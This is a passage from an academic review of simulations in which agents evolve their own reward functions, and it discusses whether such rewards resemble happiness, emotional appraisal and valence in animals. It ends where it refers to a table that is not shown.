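Here w is the current strength of a connection and ŵ is the strength it moves towards. The rates η and β, both between 0 and 1, determine how far w moves at each update. The network's activity determines ŵ, η and β. The network receives the target's current and previous apparent positions and the agent's last action, but not the reward.

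Arnold and colleagues evolved 100 agents for 1,500 generations and repeated this five times, with similar results. In the run they analysed most closely, reward-driven learning appeared in generation 3 and neuromodulation began to help in generation 5. From about generation 10, agents could learn something with the reinforcement learning algorithm switched off. After about generation 100 the algorithm made little difference, and by the end it had stopped changing the connections.

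Early agents set off in all directions. Later ones began each life by moving in much the same direction and then curved towards the target, which suggests that they used their first steps to find the angle. Three comparison runs show what the combination of reward and neuromodulation contributed:

| Forms of learning that could evolve | Performance of the evolved agents |
|---|---|
| Reward only | About 0.7 after 50 trials |
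| Reward, and neuromodulation driven by a single number | About 0.75 after 50 trials |
| Reward and unrestricted neuromodulation | Above 0.9 after 5 trials |
| Neuromodulation only | Fitness stayed around zero |

The standard algorithm, starting from an unevolved network, needed more than 3,000 trials to reach high scores, so the final agents learned over 300 times faster.

Arnold and colleagues' main evidence that reward-driven learning helped neuromodulated learning to evolve is that neuromodulation alone failed. But half of the mutations to the weights that control neuromodulation were not random. They used gradients to make the child reproduce what its parent had learned, with more emphasis on tasks where the parent had earned more reward. Without reward-driven learning, early parents had learned almost nothing worth copying, so that run also lost most of the benefit of the guided mutations.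 Repeating the comparison with only random mutations would show how much reward-driven learning helps by itself.

The experiment shows that a population can come to rely on reward-driven learning and later stop using it. It is weaker evidence of how such learning begins, because the algorithm was ready-made and evolution had only to raise its learning rate above zero. The reward was also tied directly to fitness, which was an agent's average reward over all trials. A separate evolved reward might have lasted longer or disappeared sooner.

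The agents could do without reward because the target was worth approaching in every life and only the angle was unknown. If the target were food in some lives and poison in others, an agent could not tell which from the target's apparent movement. The agent would need some way to judge, after arriving, whether the result was good or bad.

Arnold and colleagues also cite experiments in which rats that became sick associated the sickness with the taste of what they drank, even after a long delay, rather than with sights or sounds. In other experiments they cite, rats learned a maze before finding any reward in it. Other information made learning more efficient in both cases, but the animal still needs an evaluation to act on what it has learned. The sickness has to be bad for the rat to avoid the taste, and the rat in the maze needs a reason to go to one part instead of another.

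### Rewarding agents for fitness

In a simulation, the designer can reward agents for fitness itself. The difficulty is that an agent's fitness may depend on events late in its life or after its death. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, spread this reward over the agent's life. At each step, agent i receives

rᵢ = Σⱼ k(i, j),

the sum over all living agents j of k(i, j), the fraction of genes that i and j share. An agent with three living clones and two relatives that share half its genes receives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, counting itself. At death it receives a final reward for all the later steps at which its genes survive in others, with later steps counting for less. The learning algorithm estimates this amount from the value functions of the surviving relatives.

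The agents live on a grid for up to 50 steps. They eat one unit of food per step, and can attack their neighbours and reproduce. In the simpler of two worlds, offspring are clones, so any other agent is either full kin or unrelated. Abrantes and colleagues describe four eras of training. Agents first learned to survive and to attack others. They then began to reproduce, and fights within families increased. These fights decreased when agents learned to recognise kin and spare them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives eat them, which gave the young half of their food. When the experimenters blocked attacks within one family at this stage, that family shrank.

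For comparison, Abrantes and colleagues evolved policies directly with CMA-ES, a search that samples many sets of network weights and moves towards the more successful ones. With the same number of processors, agents that learned from the kinship reward formed larger populations, lived longer and had more offspring. When the two kinds of family shared a world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. But CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which other agents are also changing. The experiment compares two ways of finding a policy, and because no group had an evolved reward, it does not show whether a separate reward would have done better.

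Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is possible only in a simulation, because it comes from outside the agent. No animal can register how many distant relatives are alive, let alone how many will be alive after its death, so selection could not have given an animal this reward.

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) propose related rewards based on *inclusive fitness*, which weights benefits to relatives by how closely related they are. They tested one version in a game where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other's, where h is the fraction of genes they share. Cooperating therefore changes an agent's reward by hb − c, which is positive when h is greater than c/b. If b is twice c, an agent should cooperate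 with those that share more than half its genes.

In a network of 64 agents that could recognise one another, the agents learned to help relatives in agreement with *Hamilton's rule*, the biologists' condition for such help. This is a modest test, since each agent only had to find the better of two actions from its immediate reward, and arithmetic determines which action is better. In a second experiment, agents that could not recognise their opponents cooperated more when they mostly met relatives.

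For worlds where agents move, feed and reproduce, Rosseau and colleagues propose three more rewards but do not test them:

- The *longevity* reward counts each related genotype once while at least one copy is alive.
- The *replication* reward is positive when relatives are born and negative when they die.
- The *combined* reward counts every living relative at each step, as Abrantes and colleagues had already done.

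The choice could matter because, without discounting, the replication reward over a life adds up to the change in the number of relatives between birth and death, weighted by kinship. An agent whose family grew and then collapsed would get no net reward for the years when the family was large, whereas the combined reward would count those years.

### How limited the agents were

The success of the kinship reward is compatible with the argument that bounded agents do better with a reward other than fitness, because that argument also implies that a less limited agent has less to gain from a separate reward. Abrantes and colleagues had removed some important limits. Their agents live for at most 50 steps, but training continues across many lives, with 400 copies of the world running in parallel, so newborns can already do what earlier agents learned. The agents also receive their family's size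 and their kinship to nearby agents as inputs. Kanagawa and Doya's newborns, by contrast, had to learn everything within one short life.

Even with these advantages, agents learned slowly from the kinship reward, so Abrantes and colleagues sometimes replaced it with the food that relatives had just collected, weighted by kinship. A newborn has ten units of food, so if it finds nothing, about ten steps pass before it starves and the count of relatives falls. The food reward reflects poor foraging immediately. With the original reward, families went through the same four eras but took longer and progressed less evenly. This is some evidence for the boundedness argument, though Abrantes and colleagues did not compare how well the two rewards worked in the end.

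Selection can also reduce an agent's limits instead of changing its reward. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), the task's reward directly controls how connections change during the agent's life, while evolution improves the network's structure. The paper reports excellent results on continuous control tasks, with no special circuits evolved to produce a learning signal.

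A better test of boundedness would start every newborn in Abrantes and colleagues' world with an untrained network and vary its lifespan. If the argument is right, the food reward should have its greatest advantage when agents live just long enough to learn from it, and the kinship reward should catch up as they live longer.

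## Do evolved rewards resemble human and animal feelings?

People soon get used to a pay rise, which psychologists call *habituation*. They also judge what they have against what they hoped for and what their neighbours have. Both tendencies seem wasteful because they make people less happy with the same goods. Some researchers have asked whether selection would favour an internal reward with these features. Others have compared evolved rewards with the evaluations that some psychologists think produce emotions.

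### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking options. Like Robson, and like Samuelson and Swinkels, they work out which utility function selection would eventually favour, without simulating evolution. Their agent knows how much food each option is likely to yield and chooses the one it expects to bring the most happiness.

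In the model, happiness has a floor and a ceiling, set here at 0 and 1, because a finite brain can produce only a limited range of signals. The agent also cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. Each limit matters only because of the other. Without a ceiling, a steep enough scale would make any difference noticeable. If the agent could notice every difference, any scale on which more food brings more happiness would work.

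Suppose a vole can gather up to 100 berries a day and each berry adds 0.01 to its happiness. The best bush yields 21 berries a day on average and the next best yields 20. Daily harvests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The vole expects 0.21 happiness from the best bush and 0.20 from the next best. If it can't notice differences in happiness of 0.05 or less, it can't tell the best bush from any bush that averages 16 berries or more.

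Suppose the vole's happiness is 1 on days when it gathers more than 20.5 berries and 0 on other days. The better bush yields more than that on about 60 per cent of days, and the other bush on about 40 per cent. Expected happiness now differs by 0.2 between the bushes, which the vole notices easily.

Rayo and Becker prove that the best scale always has a single step like this one. As the agent's sensitivity improves, the step moves to the average yield of the best option, so happiness depends on whether the outcome exceeds that average. The jump is abrupt partly because the model is simple. If extreme happiness strains the body, the best scale becomes a smooth S-shaped curve.

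Habituation arises when the environment changes. If a good season adds 40 berries to every bush, the vole passes the old mark every day at both bushes and can no longer tell them apart, so the mark has to rise to about 60.5. The vole then gathers about three times as many berries as before but is happy no more often. Rayo and Becker compare such adjustments to a pupil opening in the dark. In their simplest case, where changes in yield carry over from one day to the next, the best mark is yesterday's harvest. Once the agent always chooses well, its happiness depends only on luck.

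If happiness depends on how today's harvest compares with yesterday's, an agent that discounts the future has no reason to harvest less today to make tomorrow's comparison easier, even if it foresees the effect. Holding back would lower its expected happiness today by as much as it would raise it tomorrow, and the agent gives more weight to today.

Comparison with peers has a similar explanation. Suppose the weather raises or lowers every vole's harvest by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 10. Harvests from the two bushes now pass a fixed mark almost equally often, and the difference in expected happiness falls below 0.04, too little for the vole to notice. If the vole instead compares its harvest with the average of many neighbours that choose well, the effect of the weather cancels out and the difference returns to 0.2.

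When habits and peers both matter, the simplest version of the model gives this mark:

own last harvest + neighbours' current harvest − neighbours' last harvest

If a person's income stays at 50 while the neighbours' income rises from 50 to 60 and stays there, the mark in the year of the rise is 50 + 60 − 50 = 60, and the person falls short by 10. A year later the mark is 50 + 60 − 60 = 50, and the person meets it. The model therefore predicts that people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own. This prediction is more specific than the claim that people dislike being poorer than others, so it is a better test of the theory.

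The agent in this model does not learn from its happiness, because it already knows the odds. The argument explains why a signal for comparing options should adapt to circumstances, but it does not show whether an agent could learn well from a reward that adapts.

### Expectations and aspirations in a learner

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, addressed the question of learning by treating it as an optimal reward problem. Their agents receive

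w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the objective reward, the score used to evaluate the agent in the outer loop. Q is the agent's current estimate for the action it has just taken, so the middle term compares the outcome with expectations. The last term compares the outcome with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The three weights lie between 0 and 1. Dubey and colleagues tested 1,330 combinations of weights with a range of aspirations, and tuned the learning rate and the amount of random action for each. The agents used Q-learning with initial estimates of zero.

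The agents lived on grids with walls, food worth 1, poison worth −1 and traps that were hard to leave. In some worlds an agent that found the food could stay there and collect 1 at every step. In others, reaching the food sent it to a random place, and it had to find its way back. The table gives the average objective reward over a lifetime for the best agent of each kind.

| World | Steps in a life | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
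|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, agent is sent away from the food | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, agent is sent away from the food | 12,500 | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

The aspiration term helped in every world, mainly by making agents explore. With an aspiration of 0.9, an empty cell gives a reward of −0.9, which drives the agent to new cells, as the small penalties for hungry steps did in Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty world.

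The comparison term may not represent comparison at all, because with a fixed aspiration it only subtracts a constant, ρ, from every reward. That is potential-based shaping with the same potential, ρ/(1 − γ), in every state. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.05, the potential is 5, and each step adds 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05. By Wiewiora's result, the agent should behave exactly like one that is rewarded only for the objective outcome and starts with all its estimates at 5 instead of 0. Dubey and colleagues report that they compared aspirations with high starting estimates and could not reduce one to the other. But for a Q-learner with a fixed aspiration and a fixed learning rate, raising the starting estimates by ρ/(1 − γ) has exactly the same effect as the aspiration. The comparing agent's advantage over the agent rewarded only for the objective outcome may therefore come largely from the latter's low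 starting estimates.

The expectation term lets an agent quickly leave a place where food has disappeared, which a constant aspiration alone cannot do. Dubey and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four cells where the agent can stay at the food. The estimate for staying settles at 100 for an agent with only the objective reward, at 5 for one with only an aspiration of 0.95, and at 1.04 for one with both the aspiration and expectation terms. If the food then disappears and the agents learn at the fastest possible rate, one empty step lowers these estimates to 99, 4 and −0.96. The agent with only the objective reward waits a long time in the empty cell, while the agent with both terms leaves almost at once.

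Expectations also prevented agents in the larger world from learning to avoid food. When the agent always returned to the same starting area after eating, an aspiration alone could lower its estimate of that area's value with each visit. The agent then began to avoid the food because eating led back there. From the cell next to the food, one agent had learned a route of three steps instead of one. The expectation term kept the estimates from falling so far because it added reward when the agent expected something bad and got nothing. Lowering the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through life also helped. Dubey and colleagues describe this as better than adding expectations, although they give the same average score, 145.15, for both.

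### Lasting dissatisfaction

Dubey and colleagues treat the internal reward as the agent's momentary happiness, an assumption they call simplistic. On this reading, the most successful agents in the grid worlds tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets an internal reward of 0.1 for standing in an empty cell, so it is content there and will probably never find the food. Agents with very high aspirations are unhappy and also do badly, because everything they try disappoints them.

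The dissatisfaction is easier to calculate in a simpler task, in which an agent makes 5,000 choices among ten options with uncertain payoffs. The best option yields 1 on average, and the others average between −1 and 0.9. Agents with the objective reward earned 4,384, and those with a fixed aspiration of 3.5 earned 4,649. But even if an agent with this aspiration always picks the best option, its average internal reward stays at −2.5. When all the options were nearly as good as the best, the aspiration still left agents dissatisfied but brought no benefit (4,786 against 4,792).

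In another version, the average payoffs drifted at every step. The best strategy in the search was an aspiration that started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 with each choice. These agents earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for agents with only the objective reward. The aspiration reached about 26.5 by the end of life, but the agents earned only about 7 per choice on average, so the most successful agents became less and less satisfied.

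By the argument about starting estimates, an agent with a fixed aspiration in the grid worlds has an equally successful counterpart that receives 0 in an empty cell instead of a penalty. The counterpart explores because its estimates of reward start too high. If internal reward is happiness, the penalised agent is much less happy than its counterpart, though they behave identically. Selection for behaviour alone would not favour either, so we can't conclude that it had to produce the less happy one.

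Dubey and colleagues suggest that their explanation holds regardless of the agent's constraints, whereas Rayo and Becker's relies on limits in measurement. But Dubey and colleagues' agents are limited too, because they explore crudely. When payoffs were stable, a standard method that gives a bonus to seldom-tried options earned 4,876, more than any agent with an aspiration, including one whose aspiration rose over time, which earned 4,796. The standard method lost its lead after a sudden change in payoffs, which it was not designed to handle. These results fit the view that an internal reward helps by making up for a learner's weaknesses.

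### Signals that resemble appraisals

*Appraisal theories* hold that emotions arise when a person evaluates how a situation bears on them, for example whether it is new, pleasant or under their control. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) asked whether rewards evolved only for usefulness would contain similar evaluations.

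The researchers used genetic programming, following Niekum and colleagues. Each reward function was a formula built from information about the agent's history, such as how often it had visited a place or how valuable an action seemed. The agents foraged in small grid worlds with limited perception, and their fitness was the number of prey they caught. The researchers extracted five signals from the most successful formulas.

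Sequeira and colleagues then tested the five signals in larger, more complex worlds inspired by the video game Pac-Man. They tried many weighted sums of the signals and found that these could guide an agent better than the external reward alone. This is good evidence that the signals are useful beyond the original foraging worlds.

The match with emotion is weaker evidence. Sequeira and colleagues took a published list of five major dimensions of appraisal (novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, motivational bases, power and coping, and social dimensions) and compared what each dimension evaluates with the information in each signal. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes the signals as corresponding to dimensions such as valence, novelty and coping potential. This kind of comparison involves a lot of judgement. The last column below lists matches that one could defend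 from the descriptions alone, and is not taken from the study.

| Evolved signal | What it measures | Appraisals it could match |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Expected immediate gain from an action | Pleasantness or motivation |
| Value | Expected long-term gain from an action | Pleasantness or motivation |
| Advantage | How an action compares with the best one available | Motivation or coping |
| Predictability | How likely an action is to lead to a particular state | Novelty or coping |
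| Novelty | How unfamiliar a state is | Novelty |

These options allow 16 different matchings, and no result would have counted as a failure to match. None of the signals is social, for example, but this did not count against the theory. The signals are also based on quantities that most reinforcement learning algorithms already calculate. Any list of useful facts about a situation is likely to include how good, how new and how predictable it is, so some overlap with appraisal theory was probable from the start. A stricter test would give psychologists the unlabelled formulas, mixed with formulas from agents that did badly, and check whether those from successful agents matched the appraisals better.

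### Other explanations for the resemblance

If a simulation shows that a feature would have been useful to a certain learner, it is more plausible that selection favoured the feature in animals, but they may have it for another reason. *Emergent dynamics of joy, distress, hope and fear in reinforcement learning agents* derives joy and distress from the signal that updates an agent's estimates, and hope and fear from the value of its current state. The agent is an ordinary learner with no special term for habituation, but its joy still habituates because the updates shrink as it learns what to expect. Similarly, the vole's first meal produced a prediction error of 1, and after many trips the same meal produced none. If joy corresponds to this error, any animal that learns from prediction errors will get used to good things, so habituation does not require a specially evolved reward.

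Some resemblances are also unsurprising because researchers chose the candidate terms. Dubey and colleagues took expectations and aspirations from research on happiness. Their search could have rejected either term by giving it a weight of zero, but it could not have found a third term that worked better. Earlier, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) built the reward from four dimensions of appraisal chosen in advance. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) goes further and requires each of its six signals to correspond to a recognised appraisal. It then imitates anxiety by penalising low coping potential, and mania by penalising high coping potential. Such a model can help researchers study what happens when an appraisal goes wrong, but it resembles emotion because it was designed to. The genetic programming study is less open to this objection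 because its formulas could combine many kinds of information.

Comparisons of evolved rewards with human and animal feelings should also count the cases where they differ. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, prey often evolved a fear of predators, as one would expect of animals, but agents in the same project evolved a liking for pitfalls and often for poison. If researchers report only the evolved rewards that look familiar, the resemblance will seem closer than it is.

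A fixed reward may also leave out much of what emotions do. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* objects that Sequeira and colleagues' method does not address decisions among several goals and may not easily produce preferences that change with context. For example, a frightened animal temporarily loses interest in food. A reward computed as a weighted sum with constant weights cannot produce this shift unless one of its signals responds to the danger.

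Human experiments can help decide between the explanations. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave people a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Their happiness followed their errors in predicting the probability, which they needed to learn. Variables irrelevant to learning affected their choices but not their happiness. This supports a link between happiness and learning but fits the expectation term poorly, because r − Q changes with the size of the reward whether or not the size is informative. The result may fit Rayo and Becker's account better, since their instrument filters out whatever carries no information about how well the agent chose.

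*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes how a reward loses its power over behaviour when an animal receives it repeatedly, and links this to obesity and drug addiction. The decline could come from repetition alone or from the animal's growing expectations. To tell these apart, researchers could give two groups of rats the same number of food pellets at the same average rate, but signal each pellet in advance for only one group. If expectations cause the decline, the pellets should lose their effect faster in the group that can predict them.

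Explanations of why people compare themselves with others could be tested similarly. In Rayo and Becker's model, a neighbour's success matters because it is evidence of luck that both people share. People should therefore care less about a neighbour's harvest when they know it depends on conditions unrelated to their own. If aspirations exist to encourage exploration, people should instead compare themselves with others most when a situation is new to them or has just changed, whether or not they share their neighbours' luck.

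## Is an evolved reward a form of valence?

An evolved reward may resemble human feelings in some ways without being a form of valence. It is easier to examine whether the reward plays the functional role of valence than whether anything feels it. If it does play that role, we can then ask about feeling and moral status.

### The case for the identification

An animal's pleasure in sweetness and a simulated agent's evolved reward for food have much in common. Both are present from birth, come in degrees, and have an opposite, such as pain or negative reward. Both also change later behaviour, since the individual learns to repeat what brought the good state and avoid what brought the bad one.

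Evolved reward and valence may also solve the same problem. An animal that is tired, hungry and injured has to choose between resting, eating and tending its wound, which differ in kind as well as amount. Many researchers think the brain compares such options on a single scale, a *common currency*, and Williams notes that some of them think this scale is pleasantness. A reward function gives a simulated agent a single scale too. In Kanagawa and Doya's predator world, it combines food, effort and the sight of other animals into one number.

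If an evolved reward is a form of valence, the simulations help explain why pleasures follow fitness only loosely. A limited learner may do better with a reward for novelty or a dislike of thirst than with a reward for fitness itself, and selection may not remove errors that barely reduce fitness.

### A channel that the experimenters built

Kanagawa and Doya wrote the formula for the reward and let only its weights evolve. Like most of the simulations, theirs shows what selection makes rewarding, but it doesn't show why animals have a reward signal at all.

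The objection that experimenters installed the reward channel counts more against the simulations as an explanation of why valence exists than against the claim that an evolved reward is a form of valence. An artificial heart does what a heart does even though engineers made it, and an installed reward could likewise do what pleasure does. The channel's origin does matter to why valence exists at all, and the simulations help less with that question. In one of Batali and Grundy's three worlds, an inherited evaluation often worked better than innate behaviour. Arnold and colleagues' agents evolved to use a reward channel that they could have left switched off, but they later stopped relying on it.

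Page argues instead that valence is unavoidable, because it is one of six computations that every adaptive system must perform. To qualify, a computation must be necessary for survival, appear in lineages that evolved independently, depend on evolutionarily conserved machinery, and not reduce to a combination of the others. Escape fails the last condition because it combines valence with locating the threat, attending to the way out and mobilising energy. Valence passes because a system that picks out features of its surroundings without evaluating them has no basis for acting on them. However, an animal could meet this need with reflexes for approaching good things and avoiding bad ones, so Page's argument does not show that an adaptive system needs a reward to learn from.

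### Where zero lies

It is natural to read a positive reward as pleasant and a negative one as unpleasant, but in many tasks the sign is arbitrary. Suppose that a task continues indefinitely and we add a constant c to every reward. The return becomes

(r₁ + c) + γ(r₂ + c) + γ²(r₃ + c) + … = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) + c(1 + γ + γ² + …).

The sum in the last brackets is 1/(1 − γ), so the return rises by c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.06, it rises by 0.6. The increase is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't change.

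In the hungry-thirsty world, adding 0.06 to each of the four winning rewards makes them all positive, and subtracting 1.1 from each makes them all negative, but neither change alters the best policy. Someone who read the rewards as feelings would call the agent's life entirely pleasant in the first case and entirely unpleasant in the second.

The constant still matters to an agent that has yet to learn this policy. Compare two Q-learners. One receives reward r and has estimates Q. The other receives r + c, and all its estimates are higher by c/(1 − γ). After each step, the second agent moves its estimate towards

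r + c + γ[max Q(s′, b) + c/(1 − γ)] = r + γ max Q(s′, b) + c/(1 − γ),

which is higher than the first agent's target by the same amount as before. The gap between their estimates never changes. If they choose actions by comparing estimates, they always behave alike. A constant therefore makes no difference if the starting estimates rise to match it. If they stay at zero, adding c has the same effect as lowering them by c/(1 − γ).

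Suppose a vole repeatedly chooses between two bushes, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 2. Its discount factor is γ = 0.5, its estimates start at zero, and it always picks the bush with the higher estimate. If it tries the poorer bush first, that bush's estimate rises above zero and the vole never tries the other. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, they become −2 and −1. Each visit then lowers the estimate for the bush it has just tried, so the vole switches between them until the estimate for the poorer bush falls below −2, the true value of always choosing the better one. After that it stays at the better bush. The negative rewards make the vole explore, but this alone does not make them unpleasant.

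Some agents do have a meaningful zero. In Batali and Grundy's direct design, a score above 0.5 strengthens an action and any other score weakens it, so adding a constant to the scores would change what the agent learns. The sign also matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long rewards continue. The acrobot's reward of −1 per step encourages it to finish quickly, whereas +1 per step would encourage it never to finish. Death does not seem to give animals a zero of this kind, because an animal cannot learn from its own death.

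Someone who identifies evolved reward with valence could also appeal to an unresolved debate, mentioned by Williams, over whether the brain represents pleasantness and unpleasantness on one dimension or two. If the brain has a separate mechanism for each, adding a constant to the reward could move an event from one mechanism to the other and change how the animal responds. The ordinary Q-learners in these simulations have no such division, so the sign of their reward is weak evidence of anything like pleasure or pain.

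The reward prediction error does not have this problem. If we add c to every reward and c/(1 − γ) to every value, the additions to r + γV(s′) − V(s) cancel, since c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = 0. A positive error means things went better than the agent expected, whatever the constant.

### Reward, value or prediction error

It is also unclear which quantity in an agent should correspond to valence. The vole that had learned the way from its burrow to the berry bush shows how much the choice matters:

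| What happens to the vole | Reward | Value of its location | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reaches the hedge as usual | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| It eats at the bush as usual | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It finds the bush bare | 0 | 1, until the vole lowers its estimate | −1 |

If valence is reward, the vole enjoys only the meal and is indifferent to a bare bush. If valence is value, it is content all the way to the bush. If valence is prediction error, an experienced vole takes no pleasure in its usual meal but suffers when the meal is missing. None of these fully matches ordinary experience, since people enjoy looking forward to a meal, enjoy eating it even when they expected it, and feel disappointed when it doesn't arrive. Valence may therefore depend on more than one of these quantities.

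### Liking and wanting

Berridge and colleagues distinguish *liking*, the pleasure that something gives, from *wanting*, its power to attract and motivate. Researchers measure liking in animals by their facial reactions to tastes. Opioids alter these reactions, while drugs that act on dopamine mostly do not. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine. People with addictions often want a drug intensely even though it no longer gives them much pleasure.

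Kanagawa and Doya compare liking to a learning agent's reward function, wanting to its learned policy, and learning to the process of learning its value function. On this analogy, an agent wants something it does not like when its policy has not yet adjusted to its current rewards. For example, an agent could keep looking for a food out of habit after the food stopped being rewarding. But the agent should eventually unlearn the habit, so the analogy does not easily explain an addiction that lasts for years.

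Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, distinguishes liking from wanting. An animal needs nutrients, but the signal from its gut about whether a food contained any arrives late, when it is hard to know which action was responsible. Taste provides an earlier estimate. Dayan treats liking as potential-based shaping, in which the potential rises when the animal tastes something sweet and falls again when the gut signal arrives. He ties wanting to the nutrients themselves.

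Dayan simulated three foods to show how this would work:

| Food | Potential after tasting | Reward from nutrients | Learned value of the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritious but not sweet | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly, but ends highest |
| Very sweet, without nutrients | 2 | 0 | Rises quickly, then falls to 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays there |

Dayan compares liking to a loan that wanting has to repay. The sweet food without nutrients produces a gain of 2 when the animal tastes it. Later the potential returns to zero and no nutrients arrive, which produces a loss of 2. As the animal learns, this loss moves back towards the moment of tasting and cancels the early gain.

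Experimenters can separate taste from nutrition by letting an animal lick one substance while a tube delivers another to its stomach. Such experiments suggest that signals from the gut have more influence than taste on how much animals go on to eat. However, Dayan knew of no experiment that had made the full comparison in the table. Real animals also find it hard to work out which food produced which gut signal. When experimenters gave them nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often confused the pellets' effects.

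If Dayan is right that liking is a potential-based reward, many evolved rewards are not liking. A potential-based reward cannot change which policy is best, but the rewards in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds can. Their prey can keep seeking the sight of pitfalls for life, because nothing cancels that reward. Such rewards are closer to the nutrient signal that drives wanting. The extra reward that Elfwing and colleagues evolved for their foraging robots matches liking best, since it was potential-based and only helped the robots learn a task that the main reward defined.

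Dayan also considers the more radical possibility that animals have no primary reward. Evolution would instead have given them a potential that estimates something like expected lifetime from the state of the body, and they would learn from changes in it. Ackley and Littman's agents learned similarly, from changes in an inherited evaluation. In such an animal, valence would come from an inherited estimate of how well things are going, and there would be little distinction between reward and value.

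### Suffering as an error signal

*Summary of “Painful Intelligence”* (Hyvärinen, 2024) bases its account of suffering on disappointment. An agent is frustrated when it gets less reward than it expected, and the shortfall is its *reward loss*. A threat is the prediction of a sufficiently large and probable frustration, so it can cause suffering before anything has gone wrong.

Hyvärinen informally calculates frustration by multiplying four factors: the loss the agent perceives, how certain it is of the loss, how much attention it pays, and how many times it experiences or replays the event. If an agent is half certain of a loss of 1 and goes through it six times with full attention, the frustration is 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 6 = 3. If it is certain of a loss of 2 and goes through it once with full attention, the frustration is 2. Two agents with the same evolved reward could therefore suffer very differently,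 depending on what they expect and how often they dwell on a loss.

In this account, evolution still determines most of what people find rewarding, and so what they can lose. Hyvärinen calls some of the results "evolutionary obsessions", cravings for things that are neither good for us nor pleasurable.

Chronic pain is a difficulty for this view. Someone who has been in pain for years may expect today's pain exactly, so they get no less reward than they predicted, but the pain still hurts. Hyvärinen also defines frustration as not getting what one wants, and regards the two definitions as closely related, if not the same. They differ here because the patient wants the pain to stop but doesn't expect it to. The definition based on wanting fits this case better, but then prediction error alone does not explain the suffering.

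### Valence as a rate of change

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) defines valence by the state of the body instead of by a reward. The *Jacobian* is a table of how much each of a system's actions would change if its internal parameters changed slightly. Its size measures how responsive the system is and reaches zero at roughly the point of death. Valence is the rate at which the logarithm of this size changes, counting only changes that come through *interoception*, the body's signals about its own condition. On this definition, moving away from death feels good and moving towards it feels bad, provided that the body signals the movement.

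In Balduzzi's simplest model, an animal's responsiveness is proportional to

m = E/(E + E₀),

where E is the energy reserve that the animal senses and E₀ is a constant. Valence is the rate of change of log m. Suppose E₀ = 1. A meal that raises the reserve from 0.1 to 0.2 increases log m by about 0.61, and one that raises it from 2 to 2.1 increases it by about 0.016. The same amount of food is nearly forty times as pleasant to the starving animal. Kanagawa and Doya's agents, whose food weight is fixed, receive the same reward for both meals.

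The condition about signals explains why damage doesn't always hurt. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, so a stroke can destroy part of the brain without causing pain. Conversely, a false signal can cause pain that seems to come from an amputated limb. Unlike a reward, this measure of valence also has a natural zero, which occurs when the signals hold steady.

Other researchers have linked valence to the rate of progress towards a goal, or to how fast prediction errors shrink. Unlike these accounts, Balduzzi's predicts that the same error will feel stronger the nearer an animal is to death. One could test this by giving hungry and well-fed animals the same surprise. But a reward that depends on hunger could produce a similar result, so the experiment would need to rule this out.

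Balduzzi tested the account on simulated bodies, so the results cannot show that anything feels the changes, and some of them follow directly from the definitions. The experiments in which the body learned to respond to injury are more informative. When it learned to preserve its energy and tissue, injuries that took more resources to repair came to produce more negative valence. When it learned instead to maximise its own responsiveness, it became more active after an injury. This registered as positive valence at first, but the body's energy reserve soon collapsed. An animal that pursued good feelings directly could destroy itself in the same way, so learning or selection has to keep the feelings in line with the body's needs.

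According to Balduzzi, a system has valence only if it is *self-sustaining*, meaning that it runs down unless it acts to prevent this. This excludes language models, whose power supply does not depend on what they do. It also excludes a robot that recharges itself but works at full strength until its battery cuts out. Kanagawa and Doya's agents seem to resemble the robot, because low energy makes them more likely to die but not less responsive. Balduzzi adds that this hypothesis applies to the animal that a simulation represents, not to the simulation itself.

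### Williams's criteria

We can list what valence does and check how much of it an evolved reward does, instead of choosing one quantity. Besides the conditions Williams calls thin, there are four thicker ones, each with complications.

Valence motivates two kinds of action. Someone in pain may remove a hand from a hot pan, which changes the world, or take a painkiller, which changes only the experience. Valence may also serve as a common currency, either when an animal learns from an outcome or when it chooses between options. It has what Williams calls "mineness", because being in pain differs from believing that someone is in pain and from pretending to be in pain. Longer-lasting good and bad states also affect attention, memory and judgement. For instance, animals in a bad state more often treat an ambiguous cue as a sign of something bad.

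Williams applies these criteria to language models. The middle column of the table applies them to the simulated agents.

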